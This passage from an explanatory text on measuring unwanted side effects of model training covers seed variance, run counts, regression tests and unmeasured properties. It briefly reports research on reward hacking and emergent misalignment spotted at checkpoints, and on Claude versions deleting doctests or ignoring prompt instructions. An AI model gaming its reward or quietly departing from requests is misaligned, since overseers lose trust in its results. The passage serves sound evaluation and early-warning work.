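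Medians behave erratically when answer times fall into two distinct groups. Suppose a model answers some puzzles after 10 seconds and the others after 50. If the share of slow answers rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 10 to 50 seconds, while the mean moves by less than one second. A plot of every answer time would immediately show the two groups.

The lack of repeated runs is the best of Singh's three reasons. The argument about the middle value is weaker, because training that can end in either of two states might respond irregularly to a setting. His conclusion that this model's answer times did not depend on the budget is slightly too strong. Its median time was 42 seconds on the shortest budgets but about 23 seconds over the whole test, and a correlation of −0.19 over about 480 answers is about four standard errors from zero. The model probably did take somewhat longer on short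 budgets, but the budget explained only about 4% of the variation, and no evidence links the effect to σ.

An average can also hide a few extreme cases. In the GRPO run where Liu and colleagues saw the longest answers grow sharply, the average length reward stayed almost perfect. If 1% of answers exceed the 4,000-token limit, the average is still 0.99, and an answer of 4,001 tokens scores the same as one of 8,000. Liu and colleagues saw the problem only because they also recorded the maximum length.

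Sorting failures by cause can reveal changes that don't show up in the overall failure rate. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models with different selections of test cases. Two selections gave pass rates of 61.7% and 61.6%, but the share of failures due to wrong results rather than exceeded resource limits depended on the selection.

### A measure that fits the use

For a user with a deadline, the figure to track is the share of answers that are both correct and on time. Ranking models by Singh's correlation can give quite a different order. Half of the σ = 0.17 model's answers took between 15 and 32 seconds, and the budgets were spread evenly from 1 to 40 seconds. If answer time did not depend on the budget, about 40% of the answers would have been on time. The model solved 34% of the puzzles, so if late and on-time answers were equally accurate, about 14% of its answers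 would have been both correct and on time.

The untrained model can't have done better than 15%, its overall accuracy. Someone with a strict deadline might hardly notice a difference between the two models, even though the correlations of −0.19 and +0.79 make them look like opposites. For a user who wants the model to work for the whole period, the average distance between answer time and budget would be a better measure, and the untrained model would probably look much better on it.

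The designer should choose the measure before seeing the results, because with enough measures, a designer can usually find one that shows no loss. When Verma compared several methods of stabilising training, one led on held-out accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two runs with identical settings can end differently, because the random seed changes which answers the model samples and learns from. Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs each method needs:

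n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the final score across runs that differ only in their seed, and Δ is the difference the designer wants to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Verma puts s at about 5 percentage points for his experiments. With that value, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. If s were 1 point, four runs per method would be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

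Published values of s vary about as widely as that. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation of the pass rate across three seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1 point for a smaller one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning run, which taught a model to reason in Greek, with three seeds:

| Seed | Average score | Answers without the requested answer line | Reasoning in Greek |
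|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

The standard deviation of the score was 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, but how often they left out the answer line depended heavily on the seed. A designer therefore needs a separate value of s for each secondary property.

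A statistically significant result within one run doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models for either accuracy or faithful reasoning, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly their behaviour depended on their reasoning. The values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the accuracy reward and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the faithfulness reward. Each was significant within its own run. A researcher using only the third seed would have concluded that the accuracy reward produced stronger dependence, but on average the faithfulness reward did.

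A designer can make better use of a few runs by giving both methods the same seeds and comparing the results seed by seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did this with three seeds, and its new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller of two models. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), by contrast, the new method solved more problems than GRPO on the first attempt in the main run (8.6% against 7.6%), but fewer with each of the other two seeds.

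The same result in three runs is only modest evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards and found that a reward for exact matches alone came last with all three seeds, even when the researchers scored the models on exact matches. If the three rewards were equally good, there would still be a one-in-nine chance that one of them came last all three times.

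Extra test questions can't replace extra training runs, because the two reduce different kinds of noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the test's random seed. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs agreed closely, and most of the variation on individual tests came from the small number of tasks. More questions or repeated tests would reduce the noise in both cases, but they would not have shown that the second Greek run was unusual.

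Verma's formula suits scores that vary around an average. Singh's models tended either to keep their pacing or to lose nearly all of it, so it is more informative to count the runs that lose it. Suppose the Gaussian reward destroys pacing in a third of runs, whatever the value of σ. The chance that three new runs at σ = 0.17 would all lose their pacing is then only about 4%, so if all three did, there would be good reason to suspect that σ contributes to the loss.

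### Regression tests during training

Software engineers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to a program to catch anything that has stopped working. This practice, called regression testing, also applies to models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of cases, drawn from the most important uses and from earlier failures, whenever the model or the prompt changes. The wording of an answer may differ from the previous version, but a new factual error or a weaker refusal counts as a regression.

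*Alteron* (2026) tested text classifiers in this way after successive updates that included retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely). It flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons and classed 11 of them as serious enough to block a release. If each comparison carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, 81 would produce about four, so a designer should repeat a failed test before acting on it.

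*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's Claude models on programming requests. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. In another case, code from the same model passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change to the service, but a model that samples its answers can also produce different code by chance. They describe their checks as manual and limited in scale.

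Running the tests on checkpoints can reveal a loss early enough to stop training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured every saved checkpoint of a coding model for an early sign of reward hacking. The sign appeared about 40 steps before the hacking and about 45 steps before the model began giving more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Both measures rose during training, so their close match could partly reflect a shared trend, but the order in which they rose is still useful for early warning.

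The interval between tests also matters. In Lu and Jiang's summarisation run, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps. Singh saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, and tests at that interval would have found the loss only after much of the damage was done. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misalignment appeared in far fewer steps under supervised training than under reinforcement learning, so an interval that suits reinforcement learning may be too long for supervised training.

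### Properties nobody thought to measure

None of these checks can catch the loss of a property that nobody thought to measure. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found such a loss in doctests, short examples in Python documentation that also serve as tests. When asked to work on code containing them, Claude Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. The reason for the change is unknown, and a test that only ran the finished code would not have detected the deletion.

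A designer can miss the loss by measuring a similar property instead of the one at risk. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* had learned several preferences in earlier training, including one in favour of America and one about cheese. Further reinforcement learning often eroded the preference for America, even when the reward still covered it, while the preference about cheese mostly survived. A designer who had tested only the preference about cheese would have wrongly concluded that the model's character was intact.

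People who read the model's answers without a checklist can sometimes notice what the tests leave out, as some expert testers did before the GPT-4o update. During training, readers may also notice changes by comparing random answers from early and late checkpoints. This works best for common changes, because someone who reads 50 answers has a 61% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of the model's answers.
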